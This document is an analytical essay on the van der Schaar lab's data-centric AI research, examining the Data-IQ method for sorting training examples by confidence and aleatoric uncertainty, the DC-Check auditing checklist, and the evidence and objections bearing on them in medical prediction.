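# Mihaela van der Schaar's data-centric AI: Data-IQ, DC-Check and the case for auditing data

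## Why the lab puts data at the centre of reliable AI

Data-centric AI means improving an AI system by examining and improving its data. The more usual approach, model-centric AI, holds the data fixed and improves the model. Mihaela van der Schaar, professor of machine learning, artificial intelligence and medicine at the University of Cambridge, leads a lab that has made data-centric AI one of its main research areas. The lab works mostly on healthcare and focuses on reliability. It studies why a model that scored well in testing goes wrong in a clinic, and what its builders could have checked beforehand.

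Nabeel Seedat, a member of the lab who had earlier built machine learning systems in industry, is first author of both central papers. *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica, Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a method for sorting training examples by how well a model can predict them. *DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022) makes the general case for auditing data and turns it into a checklist. The van der Schaar Lab's *Data-Centric AI* page also presents an introductory talk by van der Schaar on why machine learning for healthcare needs a "data-centric lens".

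### Two patients with the same record

Both papers deal chiefly with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. In tabular data, each row might be one patient and each column a feature, such as age or blood pressure. Another column holds the label, the outcome the model should predict, such as whether the patient died within a year. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions close to the labels, usually by minimising the average loss over N patients, (1/N) Σ ℓ(x, y). The loss ℓ grows as the prediction from a patient's features x moves away from that patient's label y. A model can reach a low average loss while predicting badly for a small group of patients.

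Two patients may both be 68 and have the same tumour stage, blood results and treatment, yet one dies within the year and the other survives. The model receives two identical rows, so it has to give both the same prediction. If it predicts a 90% risk of death, it is confidently wrong about the survivor, while a prediction of 50% gives the doctor very little information about either patient.

More data helps here, but only up to a point. Ten thousand more patients with the same record would establish what share of such patients die. This would remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge. The doctor still could not tell which of the two patients will live. That remaining doubt is aleatoric uncertainty. It arises because the recorded features do not determine the outcome, so more rows of the same kind cannot reduce it. Seedat and colleagues point out that only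 better features can. A genetic test, for example, might distinguish the two patients. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible, as textbooks often call it, only for a given set of features.

This is the cleanest case for looking at the data, since no choice of model will separate two identical rows.

### From model-centric to data-centric

The machine learning researcher and teacher Andrew Ng did much to popularise the contrast between improving code and improving data in 2021. In an open letter, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, Ng (2021) described an AI system as code plus data and noted that benchmark research had spent decades improving the code while holding the data fixed. He thought that for many applications, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, teams would make more progress by fixing the data. This meant checking that different people label the same thing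 in the same way, that the examples cover the important cases, and that the team learns of changes from the system in use. Forbes' *Andrew Ng Launches A Campaign For Data-Centric AI* (2021) reported a starker version of the advice, which was to hold the model or code fixed and keep improving the data. Ng was drawing on experience with small datasets, and the letter gives no measurements.

In the same year, a study by Google researchers found evidence for the complaint. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa who were applying AI to problems such as cancer diagnosis, lending and landslides. They coined the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a data problem compounds and causes harm later. In one case, patrollers disputed a model's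 predictions of where poachers would strike, and the data turned out to be missing most of the poaching attacks. The interviewees blamed incentives, among other things, because work on models leads to publications and jobs much more often than work on data does.

The Cambridge lab accepts this diagnosis, but in *DC-Check*, Seedat and colleagues object to treating work on data and work on models as alternatives. They define data-centric AI as "methods and tools to systematically characterize, evaluate, and monitor the underlying data". The definition covers both training and evaluation data. An equally important part of it is that what people learn about the data should feed back into improving the model. For instance, if an audit finds many wrong labels, the builders might change the model by switching to a loss function that tolerates them. On the lab's website, Seedat and van der Schaar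 give a version of the definition with "generate" in place of "monitor", which makes room for the lab's work on synthetic data.

### The argument and its evidence

Set out in steps, the lab's case looks like this:

1. AI systems often fail once people put them to use.
2. The data often cause the failure.
3. Average test scores hide the fault.
4. So builders should examine the data at every stage, from collection to deployment.

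The van der Schaar Lab writes on its current overview page that "Machine learning models fail in real-world scenarios!" The evidence in *DC-Check* consists of a few anecdotes and two percentages. Twitter's photo-cropping tool showed racial and gender bias. A football camera system mistook a linesman's head for the ball. Google Health's eye-screening system failed on images of lower quality than those its developers had used. *DC-Check* also cites figures from the advisory firm Gartner that about 85% of industrial AI systems would "deliver erroneous outcomes due to bias in data or algorithms" and that only 53% make it from prototype to production.

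The 85% figure is a projection, not a measured failure rate for industrial systems. It also groups data and algorithms together, so even if the projection had come true, it would not show that data were to blame. The anecdotes show that such failures happen, even at companies with plenty of expertise, but not how often. For a hospital, the argument probably holds as long as failures are frequent enough to plan for.

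**When a model fails, the data are often the cause.** The best evidence comes from the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed models for detecting Covid-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. Their search found 2,212 papers, of which 61 survived screening for relevance and documentation (62 in the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis*). They judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

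Sixteen of the 61 papers took their control group, the patients without Covid-19, from a public collection of pneumonia scans. Most of them did not mention that the patients in that collection were children between one and five years old. The Covid-19 patients were adults. A model trained on this mixture can get an excellent score by telling small chests from large ones, having learned nothing about the virus. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images altogether. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and nearly 1, and could "diagnose" Covid-19 with an AUC of 0.68. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

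A better architecture would not have fixed those sixteen studies, because a stronger network would only have become better at identifying children. Looking up the patients' ages would have exposed the problem. In *DC-Check*, Seedat and colleagues call similar episodes "entirely avoidable", though they concede that the checking would for now be largely manual.

Still, sixteen is only about a quarter of 61, and the other 45 models were unfit too. Roberts and colleagues list poor method alongside poor data. In 47 of the papers, researchers tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Of the 215 deep learning papers that the reviewers had already screened out, 132 did not properly explain how the researchers chose the final model. The lab would also count some of this, especially the choice of test data, as a data question, but bad reporting and weak statistics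 are not data faults in the ordinary sense. The review also covered research papers rather than products in hospitals, so its evidence that bad data spoils results does not extend to systems in use.

Google Health's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina, reached clinics but had problems there. *DC-Check* uses this kind of screening as an example of covariate shift, a distribution shift in which the inputs change (here, to poorer images) while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) gives a broader account, based on observing and interviewing nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. It describes "socio-environmental factors" that affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. It is fair to call poor images a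 data failure, but that term describes the symptom better than the cause. The cause can be a dim room, a worn camera or a hurried nurse, and the remedy may be better lighting rather than a new dataset.

Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees described a similar problem. Models for detecting eye disease, trained on spotless images, failed in use because of small specks of dust. Of the practitioners interviewed, 92% reported at least one data cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project. These figures are self-reports from people the researchers found through professional networks and referrals, and they measure the share of practitioners who had experienced a cascade, not the share of systems that failed. They are good evidence that data problems are common in this line of work, but they don't show how data compare with other causes of failure.

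That comparison may be hard to make. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026, more than half of them in automotive and safety-critical work. One described a "pixel to torque" problem. When a single model turns camera images directly into driving and the car makes a mistake, the fault may lie in the pixels, the training data or the model, and engineers have to find out which by experiment. Part of the difficulty was organisational, because different teams looked after different sources, models and checks, and nobody was responsible for the whole chain. The sample is small, but the findings are a reason to be wary of any confident tally of "data failures" and to keep track of where data came from.

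A high average score can hide poor performance on a small group of patients. Suppose a model is right about 95% of 900 common patients and 50% of 100 rarer ones. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, but it does no better than a coin toss for the rarer patients. In *Data-IQ*, Seedat and colleagues give a real example, in which models of patients' risk perform well on average but poorly for specific types of cancer.

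A score can also mislead when the test data share the fault of the training data. If every control patient is a child in both sets, the model can get nearly all the test cases right, and only a test on adults without Covid-19, from a different source, would expose the problem. Only 13 of the 61 papers in the Covid-19 review reported a test on outside data, and one of those 13 tests inadvertently used data from training. This step of the argument holds up well, but it calls for both breaking scores down by subgroup and testing on data from elsewhere.

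The interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues give the best reason to examine data at every stage. Data cascades typically began in collection or labelling and surfaced later. When a physical change set one off, such as wind moving a traffic camera, the damage could take two or three years to appear, and it almost always appeared after deployment. A single inspection before training would miss a camera that moves later. The interviews also suggest that early steps could often have prevented the damage. They don't show how many failures regular auditing would prevent or how much work it would add. The added work matters because, according to *DC-Check*, preparing data already takes about 80% of a project's time.

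### The objection from model design

The main objection appeared a year before *DC-Check* and was aimed at a general belief in the field, not at the lab. In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain, argued that a model's design can make the bias in its data worse or better. She drew on several experiments. Engineers often compress a model so that it needs less computing power, by pruning connections or storing its numbers less precisely. Hooker and colleagues had found that the resulting loss of accuracy falls disproportionately on rare groups. Others had found the same pattern with differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit what a model can reveal about any individual. Accuracy dropped most for darker-skinned faces and for people writing in African-American English. The length of training also matters, because networks learn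 rare and difficult examples late, and stopping early prevents them from doing so.

In the compression and privacy experiments, the data were skewed from the start, but a design decision widened the gap between groups. Data alone therefore do not explain such failures.

Hooker argued that to repair data by resampling or reweighting, builders must know in advance which sensitive features cause the bias, and must have full labels for those features and their proxies. This is usually not possible with real datasets, and changing the model's design may be easier. Hooker also worried that people who believe bias is a dataset problem can leave it to somebody else. Hooker still held that data and design together produce the overall harm, and did not advise anyone to ignore the data.

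The objection is decisive against the slogan of holding the code fixed, but less damaging to the lab's wider definition, which includes the model. *DC-Check* asks builders about their choice of architecture and about training methods that protect weaker groups. Testing by subgroup would show what a compressed model had lost, whatever the cause. Data-IQ also eases one of Hooker's two conditions, since it sorts examples by how the model behaves on them during training and doesn't require anyone to name the sensitive features beforehand. Hooker recommended a rather similar method of comparing a model before and after compression and having people inspect the examples that compression affects most.

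But the answer is incomplete. In the lab's definition, builders study the data and then adjust the model. In Hooker's cases, a decision made for speed or privacy does damage that no audit of the data before training would predict, because the decision is not in the data. To catch the damage, builders have to compare designs, which the definition permits but does not require. The definition is also so broad, since it includes choosing and adjusting models in light of the data, that very little careful engineering falls outside it. This makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that reliability depends on being data-centric.

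## How Data-IQ sorts training examples

A model that learns in stages gets some examples right early, some late and some never. Seedat and colleagues track this using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and sort every training example into one of three groups: Easy, Ambiguous or Hard.

### The calculation

The user trains a model in the usual way, saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data, and stops when performance on held-out data no longer improves. For each training example, every checkpoint gives a probability P for the true label. If a patient survived and the third checkpoint put the chance of survival at 70%, then P is 0.70 at that checkpoint. Data-IQ reduces the list of P values to three numbers:

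- **Confidence** is the mean of P.
- **Aleatoric uncertainty** is the mean of P(1 − P).
- **Epistemic uncertainty** is the variance of P, the mean squared distance of P from the confidence.

To see where the formulas come from, suppose we pick a checkpoint at random and draw a label from its predicted probabilities. The label is correct with probability P, so for any one checkpoint the variance of the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) is P(1 − P). This is 0 when P is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when P is 0.5. Its average over checkpoints is the aleatoric part. P also differs between checkpoints, and the variance of P is the epistemic part. By the law of total variance, the two parts add up to the total variance of the outcome.

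The sorting rule uses only the first two numbers. With the default settings it reads:

- **Easy:** confidence of at least 0.75, and aleatoric uncertainty below the median of the training set.
- **Hard:** confidence of at most 0.25, and aleatoric uncertainty below the same median.
- **Ambiguous:** everything else.

Take four patients and four checkpoints, and assume that the median aleatoric uncertainty in the training set is 0.12.

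| Patient | P at the four checkpoints | Confidence | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.086 | 0.004 | Easy |
| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | Ambiguous |
| C | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.086 | 0.004 | Hard |
| D | 0.10, 0.90, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.16 | Ambiguous |

The model's predictions for C are as certain as those for A, but they are wrong. B is the patient from the earlier example whose record matches that of someone with the opposite outcome, so the model's predictions never clearly favor either outcome. For D, each checkpoint's prediction is fairly certain, so aleatoric uncertainty is only 0.09 and passes the median test, but the predicted outcome keeps changing between checkpoints. D is Ambiguous only because its confidence of 0.5 meets neither threshold.

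"Hard" has a looser meaning when there are more than two possible labels. For example, one of the lab's datasets consists of fetal heart recordings, each with one of three labels. A model could give a recording's true label a probability of 0.10 and each of the others 0.45. With the same median, Data-IQ would put that recording in the Hard group, even though the model is not confident in any label.

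To fit the default confidence thresholds to a dataset, Seedat and colleagues suggest moving both towards 0.5 in step and stopping when the group sizes level off. At most half of the examples can lie below the median, so the default rule puts at least half of any training set in the Ambiguous group, however clean the data. Users can change this percentile, and the paper's own comparison of synthetic datasets cannot have used the default rule as printed, because one dataset came out as 70% Easy. Comparing the share of Ambiguous examples in two datasets requires a cut-off that does not move with each dataset's own median.

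### The case against Data Maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues had already sorted examples in large text datasets by their training dynamics in *Dataset Cartography* (2020). Their Data Maps method plots each example by its confidence, defined as above, and its variability, the standard deviation of P across passes through the data. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous. Variability is the square root of what Data-IQ calls epistemic uncertainty, so both measures rank examples in the same order.

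The lab uses patient B to argue against measuring ambiguity by variance. The model cannot predict whether B lives or dies, yet B's variance is 0, so Data Maps does not count B as ambiguous. It would count D, whose variance is 0.16, as clearly ambiguous. Data-IQ's aleatoric score ranks B as more ambiguous than D. The lab is right that B is the patient who matters to a doctor who wants to know which records fail to settle the outcome.

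However, Seedat and colleagues also say that their sorting rule reproduces the Data Maps groups if variance replaces aleatoric uncertainty. B is still Ambiguous under that version, because a confidence of 0.5 rules out the other two groups. The example therefore shows a problem with ranking by variability, but not with a rule that also checks confidence.

A more practical complaint, in the paper's appendix, concerns short training runs. Small models for tabular data may train for only about ten passes, during which P climbs towards 1 for an Easy example, falls towards 0 for a Hard one and stays in the middle for an Ambiguous one. The Easy and Hard examples then have the *higher* variance, as A and C do in the table compared with B. Large language models often train for much longer, so the early movement has little effect on the average. In the lab's test, the Data Maps plot took on its familiar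 shape only when the researchers kept training the model until it overfitted, which means learning quirks of the training data that do not carry over to new cases. This is a good reason to prefer the aleatoric score for short training runs.

### What the second axis adds

The two uncertainties are more closely tied than their names suggest. Multiplying out their definitions gives:

aleatoric = mean(P) − mean(P²)

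epistemic = mean(P²) − mean(P)²

aleatoric + epistemic = mean(P) × (1 − mean(P))

The sum of the two uncertainties depends only on confidence. B and D both have a confidence of 0.5, so the sum is 0.25 for each. B's uncertainty is all aleatoric, and D's is mostly epistemic.

If P varies little between checkpoints, the epistemic term is close to 0 and confidence, c, almost determines the aleatoric uncertainty, which is close to c(1 − c). Seedat and colleagues use this in their appendix to explain why their plots, with confidence on the vertical axis and aleatoric uncertainty on the horizontal, always show the same bell shape lying on its side. The shape comes from the algebra and would appear for any dataset on which the predictions were steady, so it is not a finding about the data. They present the constant shape as an advantage because it lets readers interpret plots from different datasets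 in the same way.

The identity also implies that an example's horizontal distance from the curve equals its epistemic uncertainty. A Data-IQ plot therefore contains the same information as a Data Maps plot that uses variance instead of standard deviation, but the two methods draw the boundaries between groups of examples in different places.

The aleatoric test in the sorting rule mostly works as a stricter confidence threshold that adapts to the dataset. If the median aleatoric uncertainty is 0.12 and predictions are steady, an example needs a confidence of about 0.86 to be Easy, rather than 0.75. The effect is a little odd when predictions are unsteady. A patient with P at 0.80 throughout has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.16 and is Ambiguous. A patient with values of 0.40, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.98 has the same confidence but is Easy, because the aleatoric uncertainty is only 0.104. That seems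 reasonable if the model was learning and finished nearly certain. But Data-IQ would also label the patient Easy if the four values came in reverse order and the model ended up worse than it began.

There is some evidence that, in both methods, the second axis adds little information about the data once confidence is known. Swayamdipta and colleagues studied sentence pairs that had each been labelled by several people, using disagreement between labellers as a proxy for ambiguity in the example itself. Confidence closely tracked agreement, and among examples with similar confidence, variability added little information. The result carries over to aleatoric uncertainty, which at a fixed confidence equals a constant minus the square of variability. However, this was one text dataset and one model, and disagreement over the meaning of a sentence differs from two matching patients having different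 outcomes.

### Boosted trees, new patients and numerical outcomes

For tabular data, practitioners often prefer gradient-boosted trees to neural networks, using packages such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. These build a model by adding small decision trees one at a time, each correcting some of the error left by the trees before it. The first ten trees already make a working model and the first twenty make a better one, so each of these partial models can serve as a checkpoint. This requires no extra training, so a hospital can apply Data-IQ to a boosted model it trained years ago if it still has the labelled training data.

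Confidence can't be calculated for a new patient, because it requires the true label and the outcome has not happened yet. Aleatoric uncertainty can be, because in a problem with two labels P(1 − P) is the same whichever label is true. This is also why A and C share a value of 0.086. The checkpoints could therefore show that a new patient resembles A or C more than B, but only the outcome separates A from C. Seedat and colleagues use a different method that has the same limitation. They compress the training examples into a map with few dimensions, using UMAP, which keeps similar examples close together, and look up the new patient's nearest neighbours. Ambiguous examples form clusters on this map, so a patient who lands in one gets a flag. Hard examples are scattered among the Easy ones, because a Hard patient typically has features like those of Easy patients but an unexpected outcome,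 such as surviving despite a poor prognosis or the reverse. A doctor can learn from a flag that a prediction is doubtful, but a prediction without one may still be confidently wrong.

Data-IQ also needs a probability for each label, but a model that predicts a number, such as days in hospital, usually gives only that number. For these cases, *TRIAGE* (Seedat, Qian and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's errors on a separate calibration set to estimate the probability that the true value is at or below the prediction, and tracks that probability across checkpoints. It classes examples as under-estimated or over-estimated if their average probability is far from 0.5 and varies little, and the rest as well-estimated. It measures variation by the standard deviation across checkpoints, the same measure the lab had criticized in Data Maps.

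### Does the score measure the data or the model?

The lab's main claim for Data-IQ is that aleatoric uncertainty captures something inherent in the data, whereas variability reflects the model. Swayamdipta and colleagues made no such claim for their own measures, and stated that easy, hard and ambiguous are all relative to the model used to make the map. Data-IQ's score is also calculated from a model's probabilities, so it can depend on the model too. Suppose both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, and a hospital fits a model in which risk can only rise or only fall with blood pressure. The model may predict a probability close to 0.5 for nearly every patient. Data-IQ will then give these patients high aleatoric uncertainty, even though blood pressure predicts the outcome well and a more flexible model would show it.

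Whether that is an error depends on the definition of aleatoric uncertainty, as Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position*, in a review of the literature. One school defines it as the uncertainty that remains for the best model of the chosen type, even with unlimited data. Under that definition, the score in the blood-pressure case is correct. Another school counts only uncertainty that no model could remove because the features are insufficient. The lab's view fits the second definition, since it holds that only better features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty and recommends collecting them where the score is high. By the lab's own standard, then, the hospital would get a wrong answer and might pay for a new test when it needed a new model.

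Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show the same fault using data they generated from a known curve. The curve wiggles sharply on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. They trained a deep ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. On the left, the networks smoothed over the wiggles. The ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty there was substantial despite the near absence of noise. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low even where the model was plainly wrong, because the networks all made the same mistake.

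The amount of training data also affects estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers and other models on between 1% and 100% of a dataset. True aleatoric uncertainty should not change with the amount of data, but the estimates generally rose as it increased. No method they tested fully separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. This bears on a result in the Data-IQ paper, where the Ambiguous share grew as the lab added patients. Seedat and colleagues attribute this to a greater chance of finding patients with matching features and different outcomes. That may be so, but the share of patients whose features do not determine the outcome does not depend on how many a hospital enrols, so at least one of the Ambiguous shares, from the small sample or the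 large one, must be inaccurate.

Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which would make them nearly the same measurement. de Jong and colleagues object that a high correlation alone doesn't prove the estimates are mixed, because the true uncertainties may also rise and fall together. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the features of 13 real tabular datasets, generated the outcomes from known functions with known noise, and compared the estimates from 17 methods with the true uncertainties. The estimates were often more entangled than the true uncertainties. But when the researchers defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of plausible functions, the estimates were less entangled than earlier work had suggested.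 The average rank correlation between the aleatoric estimates and the truth ranged from 0.42 for the worst method to 0.86 for the best. So a good method's aleatoric score carries information about the data, mixed with some information about the model.

These studies did not test Data-IQ, and both the wiggly curve and the 13 tabular datasets involve numerical outcomes, not labels. There is also reason to expect Data-IQ to do worse than the better methods. Most of them compare several finished models that are all plausible given the data. Data-IQ compares one model with earlier, partly trained versions of itself, so an example that the model learns late gets a high score. A patient with values of 0.50, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.95 has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.197 and is Ambiguous, even though the final model predicts the outcome well. Networks tend to learn rare cases late, as Hooker noted in the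 argument about model design. For a patient from a rare group, a high score may only mean that the training set held too few similar patients, which is epistemic uncertainty that Data-IQ counts as aleatoric.

The lab could reply that a practitioner sorting a dataset needs only a measure that changes less than its rivals when a colleague uses a different model of similar accuracy, not a pure measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Data-IQ's measure met that standard in the lab's tests. The standard is sensible for a working tool, and the criticisms above do not apply to it. But this is a weaker claim than the one about inherent properties of the data. Models can agree because they share a blind spot, as the networks in the deep ensemble did. They can also agree because, by the identity, aleatoric uncertainty stays close to a function of confidence, while variance depends heavily on how fast each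 model learns.

Even a perfect estimate would hold only for the recorded features. A more flexible model is worth trying before paying for a new test to separate B from the patient with the matching record, and so are more records of patients like B, if they are cheap to get. If B's score stays near 0.25 after both, a missing feature becomes the more likely explanation.

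## What the experiments show about Data-IQ

Seedat and colleagues tested Data-IQ on four medical prediction tasks, one of which has data from two countries.

| Dataset | Patients | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 6,882 in Brazil, February to May 2020 | Death |
| Prostate (US) | 20,000, drawn from 240,486 | Death |
| Prostate (UK) | 2,000, drawn from 10,086 | Death |
| Support | 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients | Death |
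| Fetal | 2,126 with fetal heart recordings | Normal, suspect or pathological |

In the US prostate data 94% of patients survived, and the UK data are also lopsided, so the lab drew equal numbers of survivors and deaths from each. This affects which patients count as Ambiguous. For a type of US patient with an average risk of death, 6%, a good model of the full dataset gives survival a probability of 0.94, so the aleatoric uncertainty is about 0.06. In the balanced sample, half the patients of this type died, so the probability drops to 0.50 and the uncertainty rises to 0.25. An Ambiguous patient in the prostate results may therefore have had a very good chance of survival in reality.

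### Agreement between models

The lab trained a neural network, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost to similar accuracy. It then compared how each model's scores ranked the patients, using the Spearman rank correlation (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A separate test used only neural networks and varied their depth, width and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

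| Dataset | Four model types: Data-IQ | Four model types: Data Maps | Neural networks only: Data-IQ | Neural networks only: Data Maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Support | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Prostate | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Fetal | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Data-IQ's lead across model types is large on every dataset, but among neural networks it nearly disappears on Prostate and Fetal. This would make sense if variance mostly reflects how fast a model learns, because similar networks learn at similar speeds, while a network and a set of boosted trees may not. A hospital that always uses the same kind of model has less to gain from switching to Data-IQ.

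The lab also checked how often a patient stayed in the same group when the network's design changed. The overlap was between 91% and 95% on three datasets but only 77% on Fetal, although Seedat and colleagues summarise the result as more than 90%. They give no matching figure for Data Maps. More importantly, they did not test confidence by itself, which might well have been just as consistent because the two scores are so closely related.

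### New features, more patients and synthetic data

Seedat and colleagues tested the advice to record better features for Ambiguous patients by training a series of models on each dataset, adding features in order of their correlation with the outcome, weakest first. On Support, the Ambiguous share fell and the Easy share grew, most sharply when the strongest features were added. The other datasets showed a similar pattern, while the Data Maps shares hardly changed. Patients who stayed Ambiguous kept about the same aleatoric uncertainty, which the lab reads as a sign that they still need better features.

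The design made this result likely, because a feature that correlates strongly with the outcome will make almost any model more certain. Plain accuracy would presumably have improved too. Data-IQ's contribution is to list the patients whom the new feature helped. But to run this test on a feature it has never recorded, a hospital would first have to measure it in a sample of patients, and then see whether the Ambiguous share falls in that sample.

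Adding patients enlarged the Ambiguous group, and Seedat and colleagues conclude that collecting more data naively "can sometimes do more harm". However, this experiment measured the sizes of the groups, not the model's accuracy, which can improve even as more patients count as Ambiguous. The result is a reason to doubt that adding patients will shrink the group, but it doesn't show that adding them harms the model.

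Another test concerned synthetic data, here artificial patients produced by a generator fitted to real ones. A buyer who cannot see the real records has no direct way to compare two synthetic versions. Seedat and colleagues suggest choosing the version with more Easy examples. To test this, they made two versions of each dataset, one with a neural network called CTGAN and one with a statistical method called a Gaussian copula. They trained a model on each version and tested it on real patients.

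| Dataset | Easy share, CTGAN | Easy share, Gaussian copula | Better model on real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 63% | 30% | CTGAN |
| Covid-19 | 70% | 63% | CTGAN |
| Support | 59% | 38% | CTGAN |
| Fetal | 40% | 51% | Gaussian copula |

The version with more Easy examples won all four times. That is encouraging, but chance alone would produce the same result one time in sixteen, and the lab published only the rankings, so the wins could be large or tiny. The rule also has an obvious weakness, because a generator that produced only textbook cases would score close to 100% Easy, but a model trained on its output would learn nothing about people who aren't textbook cases.

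Five of the eight Easy shares exceed the 50% that the default median cut allows, and the supplement does not explain why. It gives the 50th percentile in both the discussion of thresholds and the written algorithm. Seedat and colleagues' software package returns the confidence and uncertainty scores, but its basic examples don't sort anyone into groups. The code of climb, a later tool that runs Data-IQ, sets the cut at the 90th percentile, with the comment "Originally 50" and a note that the thresholds are heuristics. That cut would permit 70% Easy, but nothing connects it to the 2022 table. The cut used for the published shares is therefore unknown, as is whether the lab used the same one for both versions of a dataset.

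### Using the groups to improve a model

Group-DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) trains a model to do better on known groups where it performs badly. It minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average over all examples. The lab ran Group-DRO with the Data-IQ groups and compared it with two other methods, George and Just Train Twice (JTT). George finds groups by clustering a network's internal representations of the examples, and then also applies Group-DRO. JTT trains one model, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

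| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group-DRO with Data-IQ | Group-DRO with George | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.565 | 0.723 |
| Covid-19 | 0.729 | 0.732 | 0.687 | 0.455 |
| Support | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.660 | 0.611 |
| Fetal | 0.768 | 0.833 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

On the first three datasets, Data-IQ raised the overall score by 0 to 0.003, and the score for Ambiguous patients by at most 0.004. On Fetal the overall gain is large, and the score for Ambiguous patients rose from 0.575 to 0.701, but both rival methods did nearly as well. If these scores are accuracies, a difference of 0.004 on Fetal is at most nine recordings, even if the lab had tested on the whole dataset. So the Fetal result is good evidence for paying attention to weak groups, but poor evidence for using Data-IQ in particular to find them.

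The rival methods did poorly on the other datasets. JTT scored 0.455 on Covid-19, which is worse than guessing between two outcomes. This is probably because when outcomes are partly random, the examples a model gets wrong are mostly exceptions, and giving them enough extra weight makes the model predict the wrong outcome more often than the right one. Data-IQ at least did not make the results worse. Seedat and colleagues say that Group-DRO is not a "silver bullet" for tabular data, and think practitioners would do better to look for new features.

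The scores before any retraining may be more useful, because they show that the Ambiguous label picks out patients for whom the model is unreliable. Ordinary models scored 0.740 on Ambiguous prostate patients and 0.935 on the rest. The gap was about as wide on Covid-19 and Support, and wider on Fetal, where the models scored 0.575 on Ambiguous patients and 0.970 on the rest.

Data-IQ can also expose a problem with a common safety measure. Some systems estimate their own uncertainty so that staff can refer the most uncertain cases to a doctor. If the estimates are useful, accuracy on the cases a system keeps should fall as it keeps more uncertain ones. The lab tested this with a Bayesian neural network, which uses a range of possible values for its internal parameters to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Accuracy fell as expected across all patients, but it rose among Ambiguous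 patients, so the estimates were misleading for the patients who most needed them. Seedat and colleagues present this as one example, and we can't infer from it how common the problem is. It is enough to justify checking a referral rule separately on Ambiguous patients before relying on it.

### Should builders remove Ambiguous patients?

The lab's most surprising result is that removing Ambiguous patients from the training data made models more accurate in another country. Seedat and colleagues trained XGBoost models with 100, 150 and 200 trees on US prostate cancer patients and tested them on UK patients, then did the reverse. They report that accuracy rose steadily as they removed more of the Ambiguous group.

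In one version of the experiment in the supplement, with 1,000 patients from each country, the Ambiguous group had 500 members, and the lab removed them 100 at a time. The median cut requires at least 500 Ambiguous patients out of 1,000, so the rule set the group's size regardless of what the patients were like. In another version, with 10,000 US patients and 1,000 UK patients, removing Ambiguous patients from the large US training set helped at first, but removing too many did harm. The steady rise therefore does not appear in every version of this experiment. The lab gives the accuracies only as plots and reports no comparison with removing the same number of patients at random.

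Swayamdipta and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for language. They trained models on the third of a dataset with the highest variability, which they called ambiguous, and these models generalised better to other datasets than models trained on a random third. Much smaller ambiguous subsets worked only if they mixed in some easy examples.

Both results can be true because the two groups have the same name but little else in common. Data Maps selects examples like patient D in the earlier table, while Data-IQ gives its highest scores to examples like patient B.

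The data differ too. A confusing sentence often has a correct reading that a large language model can learn with more training, so the sentence is worth keeping. Two identical patient records with opposite outcomes can teach a model only what share of such patients die. A small set of boosted trees trained on 1,000 patients may also fit chance differences in who died, in which case having fewer such records would help. I would not assume either finding holds for a new dataset without testing it there.

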